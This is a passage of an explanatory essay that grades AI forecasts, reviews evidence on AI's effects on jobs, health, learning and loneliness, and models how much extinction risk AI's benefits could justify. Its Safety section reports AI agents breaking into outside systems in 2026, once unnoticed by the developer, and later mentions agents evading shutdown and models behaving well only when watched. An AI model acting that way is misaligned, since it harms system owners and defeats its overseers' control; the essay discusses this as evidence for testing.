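OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year, but it reached only 74.5%. Most of the descriptive predictions were correct, including that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable. The authors admit that one of these was easy because it was already true at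 publication. The scenario also put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was two months at most.

The 65% depends on several choices the graders made. They averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A plain average of the 15 would have given 75%, and the median 84%. The length of software tasks that AI can complete was increasing at 104% of the pace in one version of their model, but at 66% of the pace on their published graph, which contained an error. For the overall figure, the graders chose a method that made their own scenario look worse, which is to their credit, but a less scrupulous author could have chosen one that made it look better.

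In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the rise may come from a change of method, since the group dropped older predictions, including those about test scores in mid-2025, when SWE-bench had lagged. The group also recorded clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, as the scenario predicted it would. The largest error was about the public's attention to AI, though the group says it may have chosen a bad survey to measure this.

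The estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research was also far behind the forecast pace. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the starting speed-up. The low grade therefore partly reflects that correction, and doesn't show that the speed-up has grown slowly.

Grading a scenario is different from grading its writers' own forecasts. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Lifland's own median for AI that can outdo the best human programmers was 2030, later than the December 2028 date from the project's model, and he now thinks his date looks better.

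AI 2027 also has two endings. In one, AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other, developers slow down and make it safe in time. The story splits only in late 2027, so the predictions the authors have graded so far are common to both endings. Even if every prediction for 2025 and 2026 proved correct, that would give a reader no reason to think one ending more likely than the other.

Other graders have used looser categories. The State of AI Report (2026) graded ten of its own forecasts as two hits, five partial hits and three misses, with a warning to be suspicious of the partial hits. Its success rate is 20% if those count as misses and 70% if they count as hits. *Situational Awareness* (2026) is an outsider's scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of that name, which predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three of eight predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too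 early to grade. Only the wrong prediction, that freely available models would fade, has a final verdict, since the three on track haven't come true yet.

### The 2026 expert panel

The results of the Forecasting Research Institute's three-year panel should be easier to trust than a self-assessment, because the panel's members don't grade themselves and many of the questions rely on measurements by other organisations.

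In its survey on when AI would manage eight-hour software tasks, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked how long a task AI would be able to complete, with 80% success, by the end of 2026. The median answers of all three groups lay between 3 and 3.5 hours. According to the AI Futures Project, a model improving at the pace described in AI 2027 would reach about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the same date. These forecasts differ by a factor of about 35, so the result should be an unusually good test of how fast AI is progressing. A result of 15 hours would show that the panel was much too cautious and that AI 2027 still predicted much faster progress than had occurred. However, the result may be unclear because the longest tasks are the hardest to measure.

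Some other forecasts already look too cautious. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster who had made predictions about AI in January found by early March that the one about the length of software tasks was clearly too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Individual forecasts vary widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expect AI to solve at least 60% of a set of very hard programming problems by 2030. The institute plans to find out which participants were most accurate and what else they believe.

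One question concerns the share of new staff at 15 leading technology companies who will have a year's experience or less. The median expert expects this share to stay near its present low level. If that forecast proved wrong, we would learn something about young people's chances of getting a first job, which programming tests can't measure.

### How to score distant questions early

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit questions about existential risk badly because the answers come so late. They propose reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what another skilled group will say. In the 2022 tournament, each forecaster gave her own probability for a distant event and also guessed the median answers of the experts and the superforecasters. If a forecaster guesses that the experts'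 median will be 5% and it is 3%, her error is two percentage points, and the organisers can score her the same week.

The method assumes that the other group is trying hard to be right. If so, Nadia can best predict its answer by studying the evidence and working out what a careful person would conclude. Hadshar reports some evidence that people who predict the other group's answers well are also more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether that holds for questions about 2100.

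In the tournament, the best reciprocal scorers were less worried about AI than their groups as a whole. The top fifth of superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, against 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%, against 3% for all experts. Superforecasters scored better than experts overall, but Hadshar gives a reason to doubt that this reflects better judgement. The two groups predicted the experts equally well, and the superforecasters led only because they were better at predicting one another. They are a small community who often discuss forecasts together.

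A reciprocal score also can't detect a mistake that everyone shares. Someone who guessed in 2022 that superforecasters would put the chance of the Olympiad gold medal at 2.3% would have earned a perfect reciprocal score on that question, while someone who put it at 60% and expected others to agree would have scored very badly. The method is therefore most useful for filtering out careless answers, and least useful when a whole profession is wrong about something new.

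Organisers can instead score forecasts of early events that should happen only if one side is right, like the cruxes that concerned and sceptical forecasters later looked for together. The tournament asked about few good events of this kind. Astral Codex Ten quotes the tournament's organisers as finding little or no difference between the groups' forecasts of AI test scores for 2030, so those scores will do little to show who is right about extinction.

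Another way to check forecasts is to ask a panel the same question every year. If the panel's median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe rises from 4% to 6% to 8% to 10%, its members could have noticed the pattern and raised their estimates sooner. Steady drift in one direction suggests that they are slow to learn. But a panel whose estimate never changes may be right or may be ignoring the evidence, and this check doesn't show which.

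AI forecasters may soon make such tests much easier. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by a small margin that could easily be chance. Professionals had won clearly a year earlier. Developers can also give an AI only the information available on some past date and ask it about later events, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes. In principle, they could give it information from 2006, ask about 2016, and score a ten-year forecast in minutes. However, the underlying model may have already learned the outcome from its training data, in which case it could recall the answer instead of forecasting it.

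AI systems that do well on ordinary forecasting questions may not do as well on conditional ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts still rate them below top superforecasters on such questions. Most hopeful claims about AI are conditional on people managing its risks, so an AI forecaster would have to become good at conditional questions before its opinion of those claims deserved much weight.

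## What AI has done to people's lives so far

Test scores and company revenue show how fast AI is advancing, but they don't measure how well people are living. By late 2026, researchers had also measured some of AI's effects on jobs, moods, health and learning. Most of this evidence is about jobs because governments and payroll companies already count workers every month, while hardly anyone keeps similar records of friendships.

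### Work and income

Amodei is hopeful about AI overall, but he gave one of the gloomiest forecasts about jobs. In May 2025, he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. He also thought US unemployment could rise from 4.3% to between 10% and 20% within five years, according to Jacobs in *New research from Yale says that AI has not yet disrupted US employment*. Andreessen expected people to stay employed however good machines became.

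So far there is no sign of mass unemployment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, up to June 2026, and ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of their work a language model could take over. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment grew by about 4% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, compared with 6% overall.

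The number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI, while it grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed jobs (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap. The decline came mostly from firms hiring fewer beginners, not from dismissing more workers. It was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in jobs where people mainly use AI to help with their own work.

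The 19% is a gap between young people's employment in exposed jobs and in other jobs, not a 19% fall in jobs. It can exaggerate the loss, because a young person who moves from exposed work to other work shrinks one group and enlarges the other. Suppose 100 young people would have worked in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, but ten would-be programmers become electricians instead. The exposed group now has 90 people and the other group 110, so the exposed group is 18% smaller, although nobody is out of work.

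This may help to explain why Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in unemployment. They used the official US household survey to compare graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026 with those in the previous four summers. Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;* gives the 2026 rate as 7.3%, higher than a year earlier but within the normal range. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one makes the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly either. However, three months of survey data could miss a moderate rise, and a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a coffee shop counts as employed.

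Graduates may not be the right group to watch. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) found that the fall in the number of young workers in occupations exposed to AI was among those without a degree. The number of graduates in these occupations rose, although unemployment rose by 0.55 percentage points among graduates who had last worked in one.

Remote work is the main rival explanation. Managers find it harder to train and supervise beginners from a distance, so firms whose staff work from home may prefer experienced people. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Software developers rank near the top for both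 exposure to AI and remote work, and electricians rank near the bottom.

Lambert and Schindler compared occupations two standard deviations apart in exposure to AI or remote work. When they examined the two separately, each seemed to explain a fall of about five percentage points in beginners' share of new hires. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI shrank, often becoming indistinguishable from zero. Emanuel and two co-authors estimated in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026) that remote work explains 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment between 2017–19 and 2022–24. The timing fits this explanation. The research group Employ America notes that only 3.7% of US firms reported using AI in September 2023, when young graduates' prospects had already been worsening for years.

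However, the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found persists when they allow for remote work, and it widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, years after offices first emptied. Remote work is therefore a good explanation of the early decline but a weaker one of the recent widening. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. They acknowledge that exposed and unexposed jobs were already diverging somewhat before ChatGPT, that the gap shrinks when they allow for education, and that it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

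Evidence from other countries is mixed. ABC Color's *Los jóvenes, los primeros en notar el impacto de la IA* (2026) reports on a study by the ifo Institute in Munich, which found that the number of Germans aged 20 to 24 working full-time in jobs highly exposed to AI fell by 14%, from about 279,000 to 239,000, between mid-2022 and early 2026. Total employment in those jobs rose by 1.8% over the same period. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) contrasts this with a study by the EU agency Eurofound, which classified jobs by how much people actually use AI in them. The share of newly hired Europeans aged 15 to 29 who entered jobs with high AI use rose from 27.7% in 2019 to 30.3% in 2025.

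Statistics Canada found almost the reverse of the German pattern. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, the hiring rate for young people fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI could most easily take over. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) found in *Generative AI* that firms in France made fewer permanent hires of young people in exposed jobs. But fewer contracts also ended, and firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people as other firms.

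Evidence from individual firms also conflicts. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) cites a study of more than 21,000 US firms in which the firms spending most on AI increased their entry-level staff by 12% in the two years after adopting it. But a fast-growing firm can afford both more AI and more beginners, so the AI may not have caused the hiring. IT之家 reports that at Anthropic, which uses AI far more than most firms, beginners' share of new technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9% since early 2025. Anthropic says its case is unusual.

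There is less evidence about pay. A Danish study of 25,000 workers, described by IT之家, found no measurable change in pay or hours, although 64% of the workers used AI. Those who used it saved 2.8% of their working time, about an hour a week. Effects are clearer in specific occupations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of an online freelance marketplace, where writers' monthly earnings had fallen by 5.2% four months after ChatGPT's release. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) found that American workers highly exposed to AI have become less likely to find or switch jobs, relative to other workers.

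### More code but few more products

The optimists' economic case also requires AI to produce more of what people want. Software is a good place to check, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier.

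Developers who used all three generations of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, recorded 180% more code changes and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases. In four large app stores, the number of new apps generally rose, but people's total use of new apps didn't increase.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to human bottlenecks. AI writes code quickly, but people still have to review it and decide what to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. For a single stage of production that depends equally on code *C* and human review *H* (the equal weights are invented), this implies:

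Output = (0.5 × *C*⁻³ + 0.5 × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *C* and *H* both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Output could rise further if AI could also do the reviewing reliably.

An earlier study in *Science*, *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), also estimated that AI was writing 29% of new functions in the programming language Python in the United States, but found that developers' quarterly output had risen by 3.6%. The gains went mainly to experienced developers, which fits the weak demand for beginners. None of this research covers the software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits could be larger.

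### Happiness and relationships

Amodei hoped that AI would cure most mental illness and give people more moments of love and inspiration. Critics worried that chatbots would replace friends.

In a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, published in March 2025, 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open conversation. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, depended on it more and spent less time with other people. But participants chose how much to use it beyond the minimum, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

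Other experiments have had mixed results. The business researcher Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person, at least in the short run. The UK's AI Security Institute and academic colleagues ran a larger, month-long trial with about 3,500 participants. They found no clear benefit to people's mental or social health, although some participants became attached to the AI. The month-long result is the better guide to flourishing, because even a drink with strangers might relieve loneliness for an evening without leading to a friendship.

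Chatbots designed as therapy have stronger results. A Dartmouth College trial reported in 2025 tested one called Therabot with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by about 6.1 points on a 27-point scale among depressed users, compared with 2.6 points among those on a waiting list. The often-quoted 51% fall in symptoms includes improvement that would have happened without the chatbot. The trial also didn't compare Therabot with another treatment, and staff monitored the conversations for danger, a safeguard most commercial chatbots lack.

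### Health and knowledge

Amodei's predictions about medicine begin only once powerful AI exists, so they aren't due yet. But earlier AI has helped some patients. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, half had their breast scans read in the usual way by two radiologists. For the other half, AI decided which scans needed a second reader and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% less reading.

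Finding more cancers isn't necessarily good for patients, since some would never have caused harm. A better test is how many women are diagnosed with cancer between screenings, because screening may have missed those tumours. There were 1.55 such cases per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Chance could explain the difference, but the result is good evidence that saving the radiologists' time didn't make screening worse.

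A 2025 study of 39,849 visits to Nairobi clinics, by OpenAI and the clinics' operator, Penda Health, showed the gap between means and ends more clearly. Clinicians who received AI warnings about possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But 3.8% of their patients later said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people recover from a cough whether or not the doctor diagnoses it correctly, so a study needs many serious cases to show a health benefit.

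AI can also do much worse when people use it than when it works alone. Oxford researchers gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what was wrong and where to seek help. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in about a third of cases, no better than those who used other sources such as a search engine. People using the models often left out important details or overlooked the right suggestion. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

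Relying on AI may weaken doctors' own skills. At four Polish clinics, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they started using AI. A few months afterwards, they found growths in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. The study wasn't randomized, and the doctors had also become busier, so AI may not explain the whole drop.

Drugs developed with AI are further from reaching patients than announcements suggest. In 2025, Insilico published results for one of them, a lung drug called rentosertib. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost 20. These results justify a larger trial, but the trial had only 71 patients, divided among four groups, which is too few to justify prescribing the drug.

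Trials of AI tutoring show that its effect on learning depends heavily on design, and that higher practice scores don't always mean pupils have learned more. In an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school pupils, some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot. Their practice scores rose by 48%, but on an exam without the chatbot they scored 17% lower than pupils who had practised without AI. Other pupils used a version that gave hints instead of answers. Their practice scores rose by 127%, and their exam scores matched those of pupils who had practised without AI.

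Results were more hopeful in a Harvard physics course, where 194 students learned about twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a good class, though the experiment covered only two lessons. In Nigeria, a six-week after-school programme with a chatbot raised test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, but the comparison group had no extra lessons, so part of the gain may have come from the additional teaching.

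### Safety

Optimists such as Amodei say their hopes depend on people managing the risks. Pessimists expected AI agents to exceed their instructions, and some did in 2026 when they broke into outside computer systems, in at least one case without their developer noticing.

This contradicts any claim that developers already keep their agents contained and notice when they escape. How far it should change a forecast depends on how surprising such a failure would be under good management. Suppose Olga thought there was a 70% chance that companies were managing the risks well. She put the chance of a failure like this in a given year at 10% if they were and 60% if they weren't. After the failure, her probability of good management should fall to 0.7 × 0.1/(0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 28%. If she gives AI a 90% chance of turning out well with good management and 20% without it, her estimate of the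 overall chance of a good outcome drops from 69% to about 40%.

These figures are invented. A defender of the companies could also reply that even careful engineers have accidents with a new technology. How the companies respond to accidents, as with Anthropic's training delay, is evidence too. The break-ins are weaker evidence about extinction, since breaking into a server is far easier than killing everyone.

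### Why early effects are a poor guide to later ones

Most firms have not yet reorganised their work around AI. If a full reorganisation removes 30% of a firm's entry-level jobs, and one firm in ten has done it, total entry-level employment falls by 3%, which could be hard to distinguish from the effect of an ordinary bad year. If every firm did it, the fall would be 30%.

Early employment figures can look better or worse than the eventual outcome. Firms usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, so a small fall in young people's employment may come before larger losses. But *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), which draws on records of US firms since 1978, argues that job losses show up before job creation. If so, early figures would look worse than the final ones.

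Money's *Don't Blame AI for the Crummy Job Market — Yet* (2025) describes a comparison by Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution of how the mix of American occupations changed after the arrival of computers, the internet and ChatGPT. The changes were similar 33 months after each arrival. Computers and the internet went on to change work enormously, so modest early changes tell us little about how large AI's eventual effects will be.

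Comparisons between groups also miss anything that affects everyone. If AI made the whole country richer, exposed and unexposed workers might gain equally, and comparing them would not reveal the gain. Similarly, a pupil without a chatbot may still be affected by classmates who use one.

Above all, the most extreme predictions are about much stronger systems than today's. An AI that helps a radiologist today is compatible with both Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction about superintelligence and Amodei's hopes for cures.

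### What to watch until the end of 2031

The thresholds below are illustrations, without full resolution criteria.

| Area | Would favour the hopeful view | Would favour the worried view |
|---|---|---|
| Work and income | Hiring of beginners in exposed jobs recovers, and typical pay rises faster than before 2022 | US unemployment stays above 10% for a year, or labour's share of output falls below 50% |
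| Happiness and relationships | Year-long trials find chatbot users less lonely than people without chatbots | The same trials find them lonelier, with fewer close friends |
| Health | Ten drugs designed with AI succeed in final-stage trials, and cancer death rates fall twice as fast as before | Doctors' skills decline and patients do worse when AI fails |
| Knowledge | Pupils taught with AI do better in exams without it | They do worse, although their homework improves |
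| Safety | Developers stop nearly all unauthorised actions in surprise tests by outsiders | Victims keep discovering break-ins before developers do, or an agent evades shutdown for a month |
| Political influence | Countries where labour's share of income falls most keep free elections and public services | Their governments cut services and ignore voters more than other governments do |

If most of these measures simply continued their old trends, that would favour Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect large effects to take decades.

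The first four rows can't settle the argument about extinction. Yudkowsky could accept every hopeful result in them, because he doesn't deny that AI is useful before it becomes uncontrollable. The safety row is more relevant to his view, but a good record there would reassure him only if the tests could catch an AI that behaves well because it detects that it is being watched. Testers could check this by secretly training a few models to misbehave only when they seem to be unobserved, then counting how many the tests catch.

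## Weighing great benefits against catastrophe

Companies and governments have to decide how fast to build AI before anyone knows which forecasters are right. They need ways to combine conflicting forecasts and to compare the benefits optimists promise with the disaster pessimists fear.

### Combining forecasts that still disagree

In the 2023 study of concerned and sceptical forecasters, the median concerned participant ended the study forecasting a 20% risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic a 0.12% risk. The average and median of these two forecasts are both 10.06%. If a third forecaster said 1%, the average would fall to about 7% and the median to 1%.

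Another method is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 20% means odds of 0.25 and 0.12% means odds of about 0.0012. To combine two forecasts, multiply their odds and take the square root:

√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173

Odds of 0.0173 correspond to a probability of 0.0173/1.0173, or 1.7%. The average is about six times as high, although both methods start from the same two forecasts.

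The average makes sense for a reader who thinks one forecaster has the right figure but can't tell which. If she gives each a 50% chance of being right, her own probability has to be the average. But the average hardly depends on how small the smaller forecast is. If the sceptic had said 0.0001%, the lowest answer in his group, the average would still be 10%, while the geometric mean would fall to 0.05%. If he had said zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever anyone else thought. The geometric mean therefore gives a lot of influence to people who are careless with tiny numbers.

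The geometric mean handles new evidence better than the average because it gives the same result whether the reader combines the forecasts before or after updating. Suppose both forecasters learn something that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. Their forecasts rise to 43% and 0.36%, and the geometric mean rises to 4.9% in either order. The average is 21.6% if the forecasters update first, but 25.1% if the reader averages first and then updates. Lohn calls the geometric-mean method logarithmic pooling and thinks it may suit experts who have read the same evidence but interpret it differently.

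The 2023 forecasters fit that description, but they also started from different views of how the world changes. One of those views may be wrong, which is a reason to average their forecasts. A decision-maker should calculate both figures and check whether her decision depends on which one she uses.

### The break-even risk

Suppose a risky step brings a gain *G* if it goes well and a loss *L* if it goes badly, both compared with not taking it. If *p* is the probability that it goes badly, the step is worth taking on average when

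(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*

which is the same as

*p* < *G*/(*G* + *L*)

Suppose AI would add two years to everyone's life if it went well, and take away everyone's remaining 40 years if it went badly. The break-even risk is then 2/42, or 4.8%. Someone who averages the two forecasts gets a risk of 10% and should refuse the gamble, while someone who uses the geometric mean gets 1.7% and should accept it.

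The formula works only if gains and losses are in the same units. Suppose instead that AI would raise everyone's yearly income tenfold, from $40,000 to $400,000, and that the loss is still 40 years of life. Entering the gain as 360,000 dollars gives a break-even risk of 99.99%, entering it as 360 thousand dollars gives 90%, and entering it as 0.36 million dollars gives 0.9%. These answers are meaningless, since the gain is the same in each case. An inconsistent measure of flourishing does the most harm here, because an author who counts AI's benefits in money and its dangers in lives, and then calls the risk acceptable, has chosen an exchange rate between the two without stating it.

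Economists estimate the dollar value of a life from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. Charles Jones (2025) reports in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person. For someone with 40 years left, $10 million comes to $250,000 per year of life. Forty years of the extra income would be worth $14.4 million, bringing the total value to $24.4 million, so the break-even risk would be 14.4/24.4, or 59%.

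Few people would accept a 59% chance of death to become ten times richer. The calculation is wrong because it assumes the last dollar of a large income is worth as much as the first.

### How much extinction risk extra income is worth

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, working paper 2023, journal version 2024) studies how the case for accepting a risk of extinction in exchange for AI's benefits depends on how fast extra income loses value. In the paper's simplest model, a society can run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. Jones stresses that the 1% is made up.

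The society should keep running the AI as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption, where ten is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about six times average yearly consumption ($250,000 versus $40,000). That multiple rises as people get richer, because their lives get better and an extra dollar adds less.

If each doubling of income adds as much to well-being as the one before, the multiple rises slowly, so the society should run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a total extinction risk of 33%. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, it should stop after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, it should never start in either case, because a year of life is already worth more than ten divided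 by two, or five.

In Jones's other model, society faces a single risk of extinction when it adopts the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting. "Longer lives" means AI also halves the yearly chance of dying, which in the model raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Each doubling of income adds | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Unlimited income | Unlimited income, longer lives |
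|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost as much as the one before | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Half as much | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| A quarter as much | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

If each doubling of income adds half as much as the last, all future doublings together add a limited amount. This is why even unlimited income justifies a risk of only 7.1% in the middle row. On a scale where a year of life today is worth 6, no income can raise it above 7. The break-even risk for an immediate jump from 6 to 7 would be 1/7, or 14%. But income growth of 2% a year without AI would have delivered half of that gain anyway, so the break-even risk falls to 7.1%.

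Longer lives matter more because extra years of life and the risk of death are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units". He discounts the future slightly, so doubling life expectancy makes a life worth a third more instead of twice as much. The gain is one third of a life and the loss is a whole one, so the formula gives (1/3)/(4/3), or 25%, before counting any income. This is also why the figures for longer lives in the lower two rows are so close together.

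Stevenson and Wolfers found that each doubling of income goes with about the same gain in life evaluation, so optimists who cite them might prefer the top row. But people rated their lives on a scale that ends at 10, so the pattern can't continue indefinitely. Jones also finds the top row unappealing, because if each doubling brought exactly the same gain, unlimited income would justify any risk short of certain extinction. If he is right, Amodei's promises about health can justify far more risk than Altman's or Andreessen's promises of wealth.

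The model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equally bad as the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and accounting for that would lower every figure in the table. He also points out that poor people have more to gain from extra income, so they might reasonably accept a larger risk than rich people would.

Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the tolerable risk. When Jones nearly stops discounting, the tolerable risk for unlimited income in the middle row falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. If AI also lengthens lives, the same change raises the tolerable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. But that result assumes that nobody would ever find a way to cut death rates without AI. If medicine would eventually do so, later generations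 gain little from AI arriving early.

### Years of life for people now alive

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) measures both gains and losses in years of life, so it doesn't have to put a monetary value on lives. It considers only people alive today and assumes they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years instead of 40, a gain of 1,360. Launching it would then raise life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 1,360/1,400, or 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 20/60, or 33%.

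He compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal, because about 170,000 people already die every day. He rejects the comparison to playing Russian roulette.

The 97% limit depends heavily on valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. With a discount rate of 3% a year, which Bostrom also tries, the limit falls to about 44%. The break-even formula also counts a year gained as worth as much as a year lost, so it rates a coin flip between doubling your remaining life and dying at once as equal to not flipping. Bostrom observes that few people would accept that bet.

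People also differ in what they stand to lose. If a launch would add 20 years to any life, an 85-year-old with six years left breaks even at a 77% risk of fatal catastrophe (20/26), while a 25-year-old with 60 years left breaks even at 25% (20/80). Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have reason to want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions informed consent. Häggström concedes that requiring it from everyone may be too much, since that would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. A LessWrong commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that Bostrom's analysis ignores the patient's preferences and leaves the decision about surgery to a social planner. Bostrom replies that the patient would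 presumably make the final choice, and that people can study the trade-offs of AI without settling who should decide. That is true, but the surgery analogy makes the risk sound more acceptable partly because patients normally choose their operations.

Häggström's other main complaint is that Bostrom leaves out future generations, the focus of much of Bostrom's earlier work. Including them can greatly lower the tolerable risk, as in this example with invented numbers. Eight billion people gaining 1,360 years each would gain 10.9 trillion years in total. If extinction also prevented 100 trillion future lives of 80 years each, the tolerable risk would fall from 97% to 12% with a future person's year counted as a hundredth of a living person's, and to 0.14% with future years counted fully.

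Another critic in the LessWrong discussion adds that, by Bostrom's reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. A third participant defends the focus on the living, arguing that birth rates are falling and that most people care far more about their families than about distant descendants. But caring less about future people is different from not caring at all, and in the example, giving them a weight of even one hundredth cuts the tolerable risk to an eighth. Bostrom says he doesn't endorse the narrow view as the whole truth, and that his models don't support any policy on their own.

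### Now or later

A break-even risk applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. If people can wait, launching now may be a mistake even if the risk is below break-even, because a later launch could be safer.

Bostrom therefore also calculates how long to wait. Suppose the risk is 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers it to 18%, which saves 2 people in 100 on average. But in his model 2.5 people in 100 die each year from ordinary causes, and 80% of them would have survived a launch, so waiting also leads to 2 deaths in 100. The two effects nearly balance, and the best delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of research saves 5 in 100 and the best delay is 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19%, which is still enormous. Anyone who counts future generations would wait much longer, since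 those generations would lose very little from a delay of decades.

In this model, an early launch is best when safety research is either very fast, because the AI soon becomes safe, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after such an AI exists, when researchers can study the real system, so he suggests developing it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before wide use. In one version of the model, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then at 25% a year for another year, and then much more slowly. For starting risks of 20% or 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, ending when progress reaches this slowest stage.

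Waiting can also give people time to learn how dangerous the AI is. Suppose it is equally likely to be safe or to have a 40% chance of killing everyone. Suppose also that success would gain 30 units and killing everyone would lose 100. The average risk is 20%, and launching breaks even at a risk of 30/130, or about 23%, so launching now is worth slightly more than nothing: 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 4 units. If tests would show which kind of AI it is, people could wait and launch only if it proved safe, which is worth 0.5 × 30 = 15 units. Even if the delay reduced that by 5 units, waiting would be worth 10 units, compared with 4 for launching now.

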